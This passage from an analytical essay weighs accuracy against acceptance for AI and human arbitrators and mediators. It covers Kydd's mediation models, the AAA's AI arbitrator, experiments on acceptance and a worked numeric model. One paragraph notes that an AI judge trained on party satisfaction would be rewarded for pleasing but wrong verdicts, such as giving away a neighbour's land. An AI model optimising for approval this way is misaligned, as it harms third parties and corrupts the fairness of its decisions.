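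Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's generals that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and the generals did not believe it. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia, and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic could believe a Russian warning of a ground invasion because Russia was known to favour Serbia. He acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.

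Larger samples give the model some support. Kydd cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which states did worse when they were allied with the mediator, as would happen if mediators persuaded their own allies to give way. But many of those mediators were great powers, which could also have won concessions by threatening or rewarding an ally.

The result applies only to warnings about how determined the other side is. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) presents a later model in which mediators try to persuade two parties to trust each other. A mediator who is biased towards one side or only wants cooperation fails, but one with moderate views of their own on the issue can succeed.

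Kydd's models do not cover judges. A mediator's warning has no effect unless the borrower believes it, but a binding order to pay $700 applies to him even if he thinks the judge is dishonest. The judge also doesn't need to tell him how determined the lender is. If nobody enforces the order, though, it may again matter whether the borrower believes what he is told. A borrower who hears that his own religion allows the lender to recover its costs may suspect an outsider of picking whatever answer would close the case. He would have less reason to suspect an observant jurist who had nothing to gain from telling him so. This is an argument for mixed panels, since an award against the borrower is more convincing when the arbitrator he appointed has signed it.

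### Do people accept AI arbitrators and mediators?

The most prominent AI arbitrator so far keeps a human in charge. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a tool trained on the association's past construction awards, for cases with two parties and no live witnesses. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, both parties must agree to use it. They check its summaries of their arguments before it analyses the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator revises the draft and issues the final version. The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell how much of the decision was the human's.

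Under this design, the parties still consent to the judge, and they have a say in how the tool describes their case. The American Arbitration Association explained why in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, published in June 2026. It wrote that a faster process "is not better if parties do not trust it" and that human judgment gives the process legitimacy.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the tool had not issued any awards by March 2026, four months after its launch, partly because both sides have to consent. That requirement alone can make a tool look unpopular. If 30% of parties were willing to use it, and the two sides in a dispute decided independently, both would consent in only 9% of disputes. The association advertises savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost, but these figures come from early testing, and it was already quoting them in October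 2025, before the launch.

None of this tests an AI judge on disputes between parties from different value traditions. The American Arbitration Association has left cross-border disputes and "cultural nuances" to later phases of its AI arbitrator. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" to whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases.

Losing parties have begun to challenge arbitration awards over the arbitrator's use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first case in which a party asked a court whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job. In 2026 a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. The parties in these disputes objected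 to undisclosed or excessive use of AI by an arbitrator, so the cases are little evidence of how parties respond to an AI judge they knowingly chose.

Parties may be more willing to accept an outsider's verdict when they are familiar with that kind of judge. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it much more than those who do not. But people who trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and the association sells an AI tool. The survey also did not cover the parties bound by the awards.

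Experiments with the general public are more informative. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate legal proceedings before human and AI judges. Participants thought the human judge was fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision they could understand. This fits the earlier research on voice. However, the participants were reading about other people's cases and had no verdict of their own to obey.

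In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 Americans each played an online seller arguing with an angry buyer over a refund and two hostile reviews. The buyer was always an AI model. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
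| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be chance. Sellers' messages did become less negative after the AI mediator intervened, but not after a human mediator did. The AI also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. But participants learned which of the others were AI systems only in the debriefing, so the experiment shows that an AI mediator can be useful but doesn't show that people would accept one they knew to be an AI.

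### Right and obeyed

Suppose the parties can choose between two judges, and nobody will enforce the verdict. The accurate judge is right 80% of the time, and losers obey 60% of that judge's verdicts. The trusted judge is right 70% of the time, and losers obey 80%. If losers are equally likely to obey right and wrong verdicts, multiplying the figures gives the following results.

| Result | Accurate judge | Trusted judge |
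|---|---|---|
| Right and obeyed | 48% | 56% |
| Wrong and obeyed | 12% | 24% |
| Not obeyed | 40% | 20% |

The trusted judge produces more verdicts that are both right and obeyed. On this measure, losing ten points of accuracy is worthwhile if obedience rises from 60% to above about 69%. But the trusted judge also produces twice as many wrong verdicts that people carry out.

To compare the judges properly, the parties have to decide how bad the other results are. Count a right and obeyed verdict as a gain of 1, a wrong and obeyed one as a loss of *h*, and a verdict that the loser ignores as a loss of *d*. Over 100 cases, the trusted judge's advantage is then

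8 − 12*h* + 20*d*.

If carrying out a wrong verdict does as much harm as carrying out a right one does good (*h* = 1), and an ignored verdict does no harm (*d* = 0), the accurate judge is better by 4. If an ignored verdict does half as much harm as carrying out a wrong one (*d* = 0.5), perhaps because the families start fighting, the trusted judge is better by 6. Whether to prefer the trusted judge therefore depends largely on how dangerous it is to leave the dispute open.

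Losers may also be more likely to defy a wrong verdict, because they know they were in the right. Suppose they obey 70% of the accurate judge's right verdicts and 20% of the wrong ones. They still obey 60% of verdicts overall, but now the loser obeys a right verdict in 56% of cases, the same as with the trusted judge, and a wrong one in only 4%. Some of the disobedience then corrects the judge's mistakes.

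Acceptance matters less where courts enforce the verdict. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. If both judges' verdicts take effect almost every time, choosing the judge who is ten points more accurate gives up almost nothing. Acceptance then matters mainly before the dispute, because parties who distrust a kind of judge may refuse to sign a clause that appoints one.

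High acceptance can also be a bad sign. A judge could give the family and the company half the field each and compensate them with a strip of a neighbour's land. Both would probably be delighted, but the verdict would be wrong. Training an AI judge on the parties' satisfaction would reward verdicts like this. The psychologist Robert MacCoun (2005), discussing research on voice, similarly warned that authorities can use the appearance of a fair hearing to make people content with bad decisions.

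### Fact, application and the choice of standard

The figures above depend on someone being able to tell when a judge is right. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, points out that researchers can check a prediction that a defendant will fail to appear, but that the correctness of a legal opinion is intrinsically hard to measure. How much accuracy the parties should give up for acceptance therefore depends on how easily the judge's answer can be checked.

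On questions of fact, a verdict that both parties accept is usually worth very little loss of accuracy. Suppose a hospital and its supplier disagree about whether a batch of medicine is contaminated. Both might welcome a ruling that it is safe, since the hospital needs the medicine and the supplier needs the money. But the patients, who never agreed to the judge, would be the ones harmed by a mistake. Even when a ruling affects only the parties, a judge who gets facts wrong will tend to lose their trust once the records come out. For something as small as whether a payment was a day late, though, two businesses might sensibly prefer a quick ruling they both respect to a long and expensive search for the truth.

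When the judge applies a standard that the parties have agreed on, accuracy and acceptance often go together. A jurist from the school of Islamic law that both parties chose is more likely than a commercial arbitrator to interpret its rules correctly, and the borrower is more likely to believe the jurist's answer. When accuracy and acceptance conflict, the parties can give up accuracy if the loss is theirs alone. If their chosen reading allows the lender $700, they can still settle for $500 to save a business relationship. They cannot give up other people's rights, such as those of a relative whose consent the family's custom requires before a sale.

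When the parties disagree about whose standard should govern, the 80% and 70% in the illustration have no meaning unless they share some further standard, so acceptance has to matter much more. But acceptance is a poor guide when the parties are unequal, because a borrower who pays only to save his warehouse still counts as accepting the verdict. Accepting one verdict also does not mean accepting the next, as Saudi Arabia showed when it banned government arbitration after the Aramco award.

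Acceptance is better evidence when both sides could have refused, knew roughly how the judge would decide, and had something to lose by agreeing. An outside judge can help by saying openly that the law does not settle which tradition should prevail, and by first asking the parties to agree on a rule. If they cannot agree, a narrow decision about this one loan is easier for the borrower to accept than a general ruling that contracts override the ban on riba, because he can pay without conceding that his religion was wrong.
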